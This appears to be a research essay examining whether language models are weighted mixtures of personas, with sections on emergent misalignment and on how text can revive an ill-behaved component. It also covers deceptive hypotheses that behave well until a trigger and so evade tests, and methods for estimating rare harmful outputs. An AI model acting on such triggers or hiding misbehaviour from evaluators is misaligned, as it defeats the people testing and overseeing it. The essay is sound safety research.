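The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. The models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. In a later experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying, for instance, that the United States has 38 states.

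The persona selection model explains both results in terms of the sort of character who would respond in this way. Someone who inserts security flaws without being asked is more likely to be malicious, and someone who uses archaic bird names is more likely to live in the 19th century.

It also explains why a change of wording can prevent the effect. If the user's request explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. This technique is called inoculation prompting. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary of the longer paper, reports a similar result for a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. It compares the difference to that between a child learning to bully and one learning to play a bully in a school play.

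Suppose a careful persona has a weight of 99% and a malicious one has 1%. If nobody asks for insecure code, the careful persona writes it 1% of the time and the malicious one 90% of the time. If the user asks for it, both write it 90% of the time.

| Training examples of insecure code | Weight of malicious persona if nobody asked for the code | Weight of malicious persona if the user asked for it |
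|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 48% | 1% |
| 2 | 99% | 1% |

Real fine-tuning does not apply Bayes' rule directly, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

Statements about the Assistant can have the same effect as examples of its behaviour. Researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the claim that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

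Researchers also found an internal feature that had become more active in versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment. Strengthening the feature increased the bad behaviour, and weakening it reduced the behaviour. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which suggests that fine-tuning drew on a representation of such characters that the model already had.

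These results are good evidence that models generalize in ways that follow human character, but weaker evidence for a weighted mixture of personas, because a single character whose malice can be turned up or down would generalize in much the same way. The explanations also mostly came after the results, and with enough imagination we can usually think of a character who would do any two surprising things. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to tell whether a behaviour supports their account.

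### Behaviour that no character would show

Some behaviour seems to count against the view that a language model is a mixture of personas. Models with advanced mathematical abilities have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered no, then apologized and changed its answer to yes. Researchers can also find meaningless strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests, although such strings would hardly persuade any plausible character.

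Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to the model simulating a persona poorly. An author who believes that water boils at 50 °C will pass the mistake on to a character who is meant to be knowledgeable. On their view, the meaningless strings impair the model's simulation, much as getting an author drunk would impair the writing.

This is reasonable in each case, but it makes the account harder to refute, since almost any behaviour that doesn't suit a character can count as a bad portrayal of one. It also points to a problem for the consensus rule. If a mistake comes from the author, meaning the network that the personas share, it will appear in every persona that discusses the subject, and comparing their answers will not reveal it.

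### Agency outside the personas

Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything besides the personas has agency, which they roughly define as preferring some outcomes and acting to bring them about. They describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation of the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is like a shoggoth, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off.

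An intermediate possibility is a router, a simple mechanism that learns during post-training which persona to use. In one example, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn a dishonest version of Alice, or it might learn to respond as Alice on most subjects and as Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither persona lies, since Bob doesn't know the answer, but the system as a whole still deceives the user because it can also simulate Alice, who does.

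One experiment shows that post-training affects how a model continues a user's message, as well as what it writes as the Assistant. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises it a probability puzzle, a task it tends to prefer, if a coin lands heads, and a harmful task if it lands tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions, which varied the tasks and which side of the coin went with which, the model consistently favoured the side that led to the task it preferred. The pretrained model it was built from typically gave each side a probability of about 50%.

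Predicting text would not by itself lead a model to favour one side of the coin. The network itself may have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters it simulates. Marks and colleagues do not think their observations settle the matter.

The answer may also change as developers do more post-training. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not find that their account became less useful that year. They still consider it plausible that future models will be less like personas, particularly if post-training rewards behaviour that no character in the pretraining text could have shown.

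### Estimating a persona's weight

If personas have weights, evidence should change those weights in a predictable way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) tests this with two interventions. The first fills the prompt with example answers that suit a persona. The second, activation steering, adds a fixed set of numbers to the network's activations while it runs. These numbers are the average activations for answers that match the persona minus the average for answers that do not.

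They proposed that examples act as evidence and that steering changes the prior. If p is the persona's weight, N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α).

Here b reflects the persona's weight before any examples or steering, and a and γ determine how much each intervention counts. The parameter α makes each additional example count for less, as in the formula for memorizing and generalizing strategies.

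Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The persona starts with a weight of 1.8% and reaches 50% after 16 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the right-hand side reduces this to four examples, and steering that subtracts 2 increases it to 36.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and five personas that post-training tends to suppress, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a certain statement. The researchers varied the number of examples from 0 to 128, tested 33 steering strengths, and averaged the results over 100 random prompts for each combination. They fitted the formula on some of the steering strengths and used it to predict the results for the others. Within the range where steering worked normally, the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The predicted number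 of examples needed to reach 50% had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed number. Results were similar for models from two other families. The formula also fitted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model well, but that model needed fewer examples.

This is the most direct attempt to measure a persona's weight, but the formula equates the weight with the chance of an answer that suits the persona. A model that gives psychopathic answers 30% of the time might be a mixture in which a thorough psychopath has a weight of 30%, or it might be one character with mildly psychopathic tendencies. As with coins, joint predictions could help to distinguish the two, since the mixture would tend to produce conversations in which nearly all or nearly none of the answers are psychopathic, but Bigelow and colleagues measured one answer at a time.

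Each test compared one persona with everything else, so the results don't show how the remaining weight is divided. The formula fits averages over many prompts better than individual responses. Very strong steering pushed the answers towards chance. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

### Do the weights change, or the personas?

When a Bayesian learner updates, the weights on its hypotheses change but the hypotheses stay the same. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) tested whether personas also stay the same when a model is fine-tuned. They compared three versions of four large models from the GPT and Qwen families: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code and one on secure code. In GPT-4.1, fine-tuning on insecure code reduced an alignment score from 93 to 42 out of 100, while the version fine-tuned on secure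 code scored 94.

Each version then played 100 different characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. As each character, it answered 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, and it answered each question ten times. If fine-tuning had only made a malicious Assistant more likely, a model told to play the tour guide should still have played the same tour guide as before fine-tuning.

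Training on insecure code changed the characters considerably. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code and to 48% after training on secure code. Over the four models, the average KL divergence from the original distributions of answers to the new ones was 2.03 bits for insecure code and 0.57 bits for secure code. The characters also became less consistent. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o's answers varied by at least four points across the ten repetitions for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question, compared with two combinations after secure code and none originally.

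Costa and Vicente call this persona-model collapse, meaning that the network becomes worse at representing different characters and keeping them apart. A loss of general ability does not explain it, because scores on a broad knowledge test did not detectably decline. A simple switch to a toxic character does not explain it either, because the original models gave low ratings to questions about care and fairness when they played toxic characters, whereas most of the models trained on insecure code kept those ratings high.

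They also looked inside one of the Qwen models as it read descriptions of 1,000 characters. In the final layer, the differences between characters were spread over about 10% fewer effective dimensions than in the original model. This drop was about seven percentage points larger than the drop in the secure-code version.

Some of the damage comes from fine-tuning in general. A measure of how consistently the characters answered fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code. In the same Qwen model, secure code damaged the coherence of ordinary conversation slightly more than insecure code did. The experiments with harmful medical, financial and sports advice showed a similar pattern, with much smaller effects. Costa and Vicente accept that the personas' weights may shift as well. But if training also alters the personas, the weights before and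 after training apply to different hypotheses.

### Before and after post-training

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that only pretrained models are close to being mixtures of personas. They write the distribution of what people say next as

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz,

where u is the next remark, c is the conversation so far, and z is the speaker's state, including personality, beliefs and mood. Pretraining pushes a model's predictions towards this distribution. Post-training gives the model one consistent voice, so that the personality it expresses depends much less on the context.

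They tested this by having pretrained and post-trained versions of seven models predict what a person would say next in five collections of dialogue. The table shows some results for Reddit discussions. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has at each word. Variety is the effective number of different replies among eight attempts. The last column measures how closely the replies as a whole resemble human ones, where 1 means the two are indistinguishable.

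| Model | Perplexity of human replies | Perplexity of its own replies | Variety (out of 8) | Similarity to human replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, pretrained | 12.9 | 16.5 | 6.4 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, post-trained | 32.2 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B, pretrained | 13.3 | 21.2 | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 86.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.78 |

The post-trained versions assigned high probability to their own replies and low probability to human replies, while the pretrained versions did neither. Pretrained models are evidently much better at reproducing the range of things that people say.

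But this does not show that language models contain separate personas. The integral describes the human population, and a network could match the left-hand side of the equation without computing the integral on the right. Kang and colleagues also report that models have difficulty simulating people who know less than they do, which suggests the characters are not fully separate from the network's knowledge.

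The range could have narrowed after post-training because most of the weight moved to one persona, as the persona selection model would suggest, or because post-training damaged the others. Eight replies are too few to distinguish a persona with a weight of one in a thousand from one that no longer exists, so the results don't show whether the unlikely personas survive. Bounding such rare behaviour requires a different kind of argument.

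### Personas under the consensus rule

Personas are the closest candidates so far to hypotheses that we can name and weigh. They are competing accounts of what the Assistant is, and we can prompt the model for each one's response to the same input before the system acts. If the persona selection model is right, training also reweights personas much as a Bayesian learner would, because a persona loses weight only if others predict the training responses better.

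The observer still has to decide where one persona ends and another begins, and the result of the consensus rule can depend on this choice. Suppose a helpful Assistant has a weight of 90%, a hostile one has 10%, and α is 0.05. Both are in the top set. Now suppose we divide the hostile Assistant into a malicious one with 4%, a subversive one with 3% and a sarcastic one with 3%. The malicious one would need at least 0.05 × 0.94, or 4.7%, to be in the top set, and the thresholds for the other two are higher still. All three are therefore excluded, and the rule lets the helpful persona act alone, even though the network hasn't changed. A network's predictions alone do not determine how to divide it into hypotheses, and neither do our names for human characters.

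No known procedure measures the weight of every persona in the mixture. Bigelow and colleagues' method estimates one weight at a time, for personas that researchers have already named and can illustrate with examples, so it cannot show how much weight belongs to personas that nobody has thought of. The persona that a prompt elicits may also differ from the one in the mixture. If we ask an assistant to respond as a malicious version of itself, the post-trained network portrays that character, but it may not respond the same way as it would if the malicious persona were actually in control.

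An agent outside the personas would have no entry in the mixture, so it would have no weight. The router that switches between Alice and Bob is a simple example. A more capable outside agent could influence what every persona appears to recommend, because all their responses come from the same network. Under the consensus rule, their agreement would then permit the action.

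## What does a persona mixture imply about eliciting rare behaviours?

Post-training makes bad behaviour rare, but a badly behaved persona may remain in the mixture with a tiny weight. Text that this persona would write and the others would not could then bring it back, because such text is evidence for that persona. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, calculated how much text this would take. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, uses the mixture view to prove a theorem about rare behaviour, and we can check whether the theorem's assumptions hold.

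### How text shifts the odds

Wolf and colleagues write the model's probability for a whole passage as

P(text) = α × P₋(text) + (1 − α) × P₊(text),

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model has read anything. (This α is unrelated to the threshold in the consensus rule.) If there are many personas, P₋ is the weighted average of the bad ones and P₊ is the weighted average of the rest.

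After the model reads a text s, Bayes' rule gives the odds of the ill-behaved component as

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

If P₋ gives the text a thousand times the probability that P₊ does, the odds of P₋ over P₊ rise a thousandfold. The model then samples its next sentence from a mixture with these new weights.

How quickly the odds can rise depends on how much the components differ. P₋ is β-distinguishable from P₊ if, after any number of sentences typical of P₋, the average KL divergence from P₋'s prediction of the next sentence to P₊'s is greater than β. Each such sentence therefore adds more than β, on average, to the natural logarithm of the odds. With β = 10, an increase of β multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

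### The theorem

The framework scores every sentence for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). It requires the ill-behaved component to have an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever text comes first. Wolf and colleagues prove that there is then a text of

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

sentences after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. In other words, the model behaves almost as badly as its worst component.

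The proof has two steps. Over n sentences typical of P₋, the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) averages more than βn, so at least one text of that length must exceed βn. The difference between the model's average score and that of P₋ is at most

2 × (1 − α)/α × P₊(s)/P₋(s),

and at the length given in the theorem this is less than ε.

With β = 10 and ε = 0.1, a weight of α = e⁻²⁰, or about one in 500 million, gives a length of 2.4 sentences. Reducing the weight to e⁻⁴⁰ makes the component about 500 million times less likely but adds only two sentences, for a length of 4.4. The table shows why, assuming that each sentence adds exactly 10 to the log odds.

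| Sentences read | Weight of P₋ if it starts at e⁻²⁰ | Weight of P₋ if it starts at e⁻⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 1 | 0.005% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 2 | 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 3 | 99.995% | 0.005% |
| 4 | almost 100% | 50% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

Returning the best-behaved of n responses increases the input length given by the theorem by only ln(n)/β, which is less than half a sentence for 100 responses. Preset instructions to behave well do more because they are evidence for P₊, and this length grows in proportion to the length of the instructions. The model's own polite replies during a conversation have a similar effect. Limiting input length could therefore protect a model in principle, but the theorem gives only a sufficient length, so a shorter input might still elicit the behaviour.

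### Estimates from Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tried to estimate these quantities for Llama 2 13B chat, a 2023 model. They acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract the true components from a language model, so they used fine-tuned models as stand-ins. P₋ was a copy of the model fine-tuned on statements that show the bad side of a behaviour, such as disagreeableness. They used the chat model itself as P₊ because it already behaved well.

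The divergence between these two models suggested a β of about 20. A second experiment measured the divergence between an ill-behaved stand-in and the chat model as both read the same text. In theory, this should start near ln(1/α) and fall by about β with each sentence until it is close to zero. It fell roughly linearly over the first three sentences, which put ln(1/α)/β at about 3. The chat model's behaviour deteriorated after a similar number of sentences, and adding its default instructions delayed the deterioration by about one sentence.

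A β of 20 and a ratio of 3 would make ln(1/α) equal to 60, but the paper's range for Llama models is 18 to 30. The two experiments used stand-ins trained on differently formatted text, which may explain the discrepancy but also means the estimates partly reflect how the researchers trained the stand-ins.

The convergence is also only weak evidence that the chat model contained an ill-behaved component, because a model with the single rule "continue in the style of the text so far" would come to match the stand-in too.

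A more worrying result, if it holds up, is that the estimated β was about five times smaller in the pretrained version of the model for both behaviours tested. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes bad behaviour less likely but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour. Suppose such training lowers α from e⁻⁴ to e⁻²⁰ and raises β from 2 to 10. With ε = 0.1, the length in the theorem would then fall from 3.8 sentences to 2.4, even though the bad component had become nearly nine million times less likely.

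### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem requires P₋ to behave badly after every text, but a deceptive hypothesis behaves well until its trigger occurs. Even without this requirement, the formula would be of little use, because a hypothesis that differs from the true one only after a rare trigger has a β near zero.

Suppose the trigger comes before one sentence in a billion, and the components diverge by 20 immediately after it but are identical everywhere else. The average divergence per sentence, β, is then 2 × 10⁻⁸. With α = e⁻²⁰ and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 1.2 billion sentences. If the trigger never occurs in the text, β is zero and the formula gives no finite length.

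This is not reassuring, because ordinary text cannot reduce the weight of such a component either. If training has given the deceptive hypothesis nearly all the weight, the model will misbehave the first time the trigger occurs, even if no earlier text has raised its weight further.

An extension of the theorem allows the divergence to shrink as the text gets longer, as long as its running total grows without limit. If the total grows like β times the square root of the number of sentences, the lengths in the earlier example rise from 2.4 and 4.4 sentences to about 6 and 19. The extension covers components that gradually become harder to tell apart, but not components whose predictions differ only on a trigger.

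The theorem also doesn't cover rare behaviour that comes from no particular component. If a language model occasionally lapses at random, like a coin with a known bias, the chance of another lapse stays the same however many have already occurred. The abstract of Wolf and colleagues' paper describes the result as applying, within the framework, to any behaviour with a finite (nonzero) probability, but the behaviour must also belong to a component that persists once the text has made that component likely.

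### Does fine-tuning change only the weights?

The theorem describes a model after training has fixed its weights. If post-training only lowers a bad component's weight in the mixture, the component stays intact and enough evidence can raise that weight again. If post-training damages the component itself, evidence can restore only the damaged version.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, propose a way to tell these cases apart. They show a model more and more examples of a task and measure the probability it gives to the next one. With one matching task and one alternative, their formula for this probability is

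(ρ × aᴷⁿ⁺¹ + (1 − ρ) × bᴷⁿ⁺¹) / (ρ × aᴷⁿ + (1 − ρ) × bᴷⁿ),

where n is the number of examples, ρ is the initial weight of the matching task, and a and b are the probabilities that the matching task and the alternative give to each example. K measures how much the model learns from an example.

Suppose a = 0.8, b = 0.1, K = 1 and ρ = 1%. After three examples, the matching task has a weight of 84%, and as more are added, the probability of the next example approaches 0.8. If fine-tuning lowers the task's initial weight ρ to 0.01%, the model needs about two more examples to reach 84%, but the probability still approaches 0.8. If fine-tuning instead changes the task itself by lowering a to 0.2, the probability never rises above 0.2.

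Arora and colleagues first tested this on small transformers trained on text from five hidden Markov models. A little further training on text from one of the five mainly changed the mixture weights. More training also changed the components, so the network gave lower probabilities to text from the other four when it had recognized the source. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected texts changed the components more, and made the network worse at predicting even the preferred source.

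They then compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The post-trained version started with lower weights on harmful behaviour, but with enough examples those weights still rose to their maximum. We would expect this if post-training had changed only the mixture weights.

The evidence depends on the Bayesian formula being the right one, but other formulas fit about as well. Across seven post-trained models, its average error was 0.163, against 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.164 and 0.168 for two power laws. The Bayesian formula did better in the small transformers before fine-tuning. When the researchers fitted each formula to the first 5% of the examples and predicted the rest, its error was 0.049, against 0.062 for the best alternative. But Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

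They suggest that post-training may leave tasks intact because it uses far less computation than pretraining. That may be less true of newer models, which receive much more post-training. Costa and Vicente also found persona-model collapse after fine-tuning on insecure code, which suggests that some training changes the personas themselves.

### Estimating rare outputs directly

We can also estimate how often a model misbehaves without assuming it is a mixture. The simplest method is to count misbehaviour over many runs, but this fails when the behaviour is very rare. In 65,536 runs, an event with a probability of one in a million has only a 6% chance of appearing, so a count of zero hardly distinguishes it from an event with a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

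*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared better methods on transformers with one, two or four layers. Each model received random text and always chose its most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Each method estimated how often the model would choose a particular token whose true probability was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Wu and Hilton obtained the true values from about four billion runs and allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

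Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then weights each occurrence to correct for the change. Suppose the output occurs for 1% of the new inputs, and each input that produces it is 10,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the original. Each occurrence then counts as 1/10,000, so the estimate is 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million.

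Activation extrapolation instead runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to its internal activations, and calculates how often activations from that distribution would produce the rare output. The better of two versions splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair the first part of any activation with the second part of any other, turning 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial ones.

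Importance sampling was the most accurate, and both approaches beat plain counting. But importance sampling requires finding inputs that produce the output, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a string of 256 seemingly random bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen string is infeasible, but treating the bits as random gives a good estimate of the string's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

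They connect this to deceptive models. One could design an input distribution broad enough to give some probability to anything the model might encounter after deployment, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action. This needs neither a list of hypotheses nor a known trigger. However, the estimate might have to be accurate for extremely small probabilities, and the definition of a catastrophe would have to exclude anything the model might do by accident. The experiments were also far simpler than this, with independently chosen input tokens and single-token outputs.

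*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that importance sampling often estimates the probability of the rarest outputs as zero because it finds no input that produces them. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Activation extrapolation avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because it treats uncorrelated parts of the activations as independent, which they may not be.

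Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For instance, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ can be split into eight steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The method starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the output, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it did better than activation extrapolation in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, as they might in a safety test, activation extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. The new method also relies on a fitted model of typical activations, which may be inaccurate for the rare cases that matter most.

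### Rare responses to a fixed question

Those experiments concern rare inputs to a model that always gives the same response. Deployed models usually choose their words at random, so the same question can occasionally get a very different response. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five models 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the questions. When it chose tokens at random, it gave at least one harmful response in 10,000 tries to 74% of the questions.

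They then used importance sampling to reduce the number of responses needed. They generated responses with an altered version of the model that was more likely to cause harm, and reweighted them by how probable each was under the original. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses, so 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

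Rewording a question without changing its meaning could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised it from about one in eight million to 28%. If the rewording did this by increasing the weight of a bad persona, it would have multiplied that persona's odds by about three million while giving hardly any new information about who was speaking. It seems more likely that the wording affected the model's refusals directly.

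The method requires access to the model's weights and uses a second model to judge which responses are harmful. Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful responses that the judge fails to recognize.

### Forecasting from the worst cases

A developer can test only a small fraction of the questions that users will ask. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the worst questions in a small test to forecast the worst in a larger deployment. For each question, the researchers estimate the probability p that the model's response shows the bad behaviour. They then take the ten questions with the highest p and fit a straight line between −ln(−ln p) and the logarithm of the fraction of questions with a p at least that high.

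Suppose one question in 100 has a p of at least e⁻¹⁰, or 0.005%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least e⁻⁸, or 0.03%. Increasing the number of questions tenfold has multiplied the exponent by 0.8, from −10 to −8. If this pattern holds, two more tenfold increases would bring the exponent to about −5.1, so the forecast for the highest p among 100,000 questions is about 0.6%.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability of a harmful response among 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole distribution. They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single question is especially dangerous. For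 example, if 100,000 questions each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%.

The deployments in these tests were at most a thousand times larger than the evaluations, and the questions in both came from the same distribution. A trigger can make the deployment distribution differ from the evaluation distribution. For example, if a model changes its behaviour after a certain date and every test question comes before that date, the ten worst questions contain no information about how the model behaves afterwards.

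### Deduction instead of sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, hopes to calculate rare probabilities from a network's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million probability. Observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results to get 10⁻¹⁸.

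The explanation of a real network's structure might be as large as the network and as hard for people to understand, so an algorithm would have to read it. ARC conjectures that every network has a reasonably short explanation that lets such an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. This conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, requires only equal accuracy because parts of some networks behave as if they were random, leaving no structure to exploit. Trained networks have more structure, so ARC expects the algorithm to do much better than sampling on them.

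If a network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested, sampling estimates its average output as 1 by assuming that the other inputs are similar. A deductive algorithm would not assume this unless the explanation gave a structural reason for it. A deceptive hypothesis exploits the assumption by behaving well on every input that people test.

A useful explanation must also be possible to find. ARC thinks an algorithm could build one during training, using about as much compute as the training itself, but has not proved this or formally defined what makes an estimate deductive. By 2025, it had developed deductive algorithms that compete with sampling on some mathematical problems, such as estimating the size of the region where randomly chosen half-spaces overlap.

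## Does semantic entropy measure disagreement between hypotheses?

Different answers to a repeated question are a more general warning sign than an estimate of how often a language model misbehaves, because the estimate requires us to define the misbehaviour first. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary after we group those that mean the same thing, and researchers use it to detect false answers. If the answers vary because the model averages over several hypotheses about the facts, a learner could query a human whenever semantic entropy is high.

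### From sampled answers to an entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, began with a problem in applying ordinary entropy to text. A model might be equally likely to write "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". This raises the entropy of its output, although both sentences make the same claim. Their method measures uncertainty about meanings instead:

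1. Sample several answers to the question from one model. Ten is typical.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which a second language model judges in the context of the question. In that context, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, use each group's share of the samples.
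4. Compute the entropy of the resulting probabilities.

Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 50%, "It's Paris" with 40% and "London" with 10%. The entropy is 1.36 bits if we treat these as three answers, but 0.47 bits if we treat them as two meanings. In a check of 300 answers, the entailment step agreed with human judgements of meaning 93% of the time on one dataset and 96% on another.

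### How well it detects errors

The usual test is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Kuhn and colleagues measured 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a supplied passage, using a model with 30 billion parameters. Ten answers to a trivia question had 3.9 different meanings on average when the model got it wrong, and 1.9 when it got it right.

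In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used the method to detect confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, depending only on the random seed. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search queries and school arithmetic. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for having the model judge whether its own answer was true, and 0.69 for both entropy over exact wordings and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

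They also adapted the method to longer texts. They split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the semantic entropy of GPT-4's new answers. This again detected false claims better than having the model check them.

Other methods now match or beat semantic entropy. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested it on trivia questions where the model's wrong answers varied between samples. Semantic entropy scored 0.91 to 0.92, while a detector trained on labelled answers, using the activations of two models, scored 0.94 to 0.98. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared 16 methods that need no such training. On questions with one correct answer, semantic entropy did no better than the model's average uncertainty at each token, which can be calculated from a single answer.

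### Three cases with ten samples

Good detection scores do not tell us what kind of uncertainty the method detects. The table shows three sets of ten answers.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra 5 times, Sydney 5 times | 1 bit | Knowledge of the capital |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney 10 times | 0 bits | Knowledge of the capital |
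| What is the capital of Georgia? | Tbilisi 5 times, Atlanta 5 times | 1 bit | Which Georgia the user means |

The capital of Australia is Canberra, so the model in the second row is wrong every time, with no sign of uncertainty. In the third row, the answers vary because Georgia is both a country and a US state. The model might answer correctly every time if the question specified which one. A learner that queries whenever semantic entropy is high would query in the first and third rows and miss the error in the second.

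Semantic entropy is the total entropy of one model's answers, grouped by meaning. It is not the mutual information between the answer and the hypothesis, which we could calculate only if we had access to the hypotheses. Kuhn and colleagues chose not to use mutual information because it is hard to estimate for very large models. Farquhar and colleagues write that they do not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

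*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) goes further and classifies semantic entropy as aleatoric. This makes sense if we treat the trained network as a single hypothesis, because any variation in its answers is then randomness within that hypothesis. With only one hypothesis, the consensus rule would not trigger a query in any of the three cases.

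Ten samples are also too few to reliably reveal an unlikely hypothesis. An answer with a probability of 1% has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once, and if it doesn't appear, it adds nothing to the estimate. The consensus rule would take the hypothesis behind that answer into account whenever its weight put it in the top set.

### When the entropy does reflect hypotheses

Semantic entropy can still reflect disagreement between hypotheses if the model's prediction is an average over them. Suppose the model in the first row gives each city 50% because it averages two equally likely hypotheses, each certain of a different capital. The whole bit of entropy is then epistemic, as with a coin that has either two heads or two tails. The same holds for any question with a single definite answer, as long as every hypothesis is certain what it is. If the question is ambiguous, two hypotheses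 might give the same 50% to Tbilisi and 50% to Atlanta, and the mutual information would be zero.

A correctly weighted average over hypotheses should be calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that pretrained models often are calibrated. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, took the largest group's share as the model's confidence, and compared this with how often that answer was correct. In more than 650 experiments with models of up to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the small ones.

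One proposed explanation is that pretraining removes easily corrected errors. If a model is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of its most likely answer. Training should find this correction if the model can estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. Researchers tested this by training small adapters to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. The models whose answers were easiest to predict were also the best calibrated.

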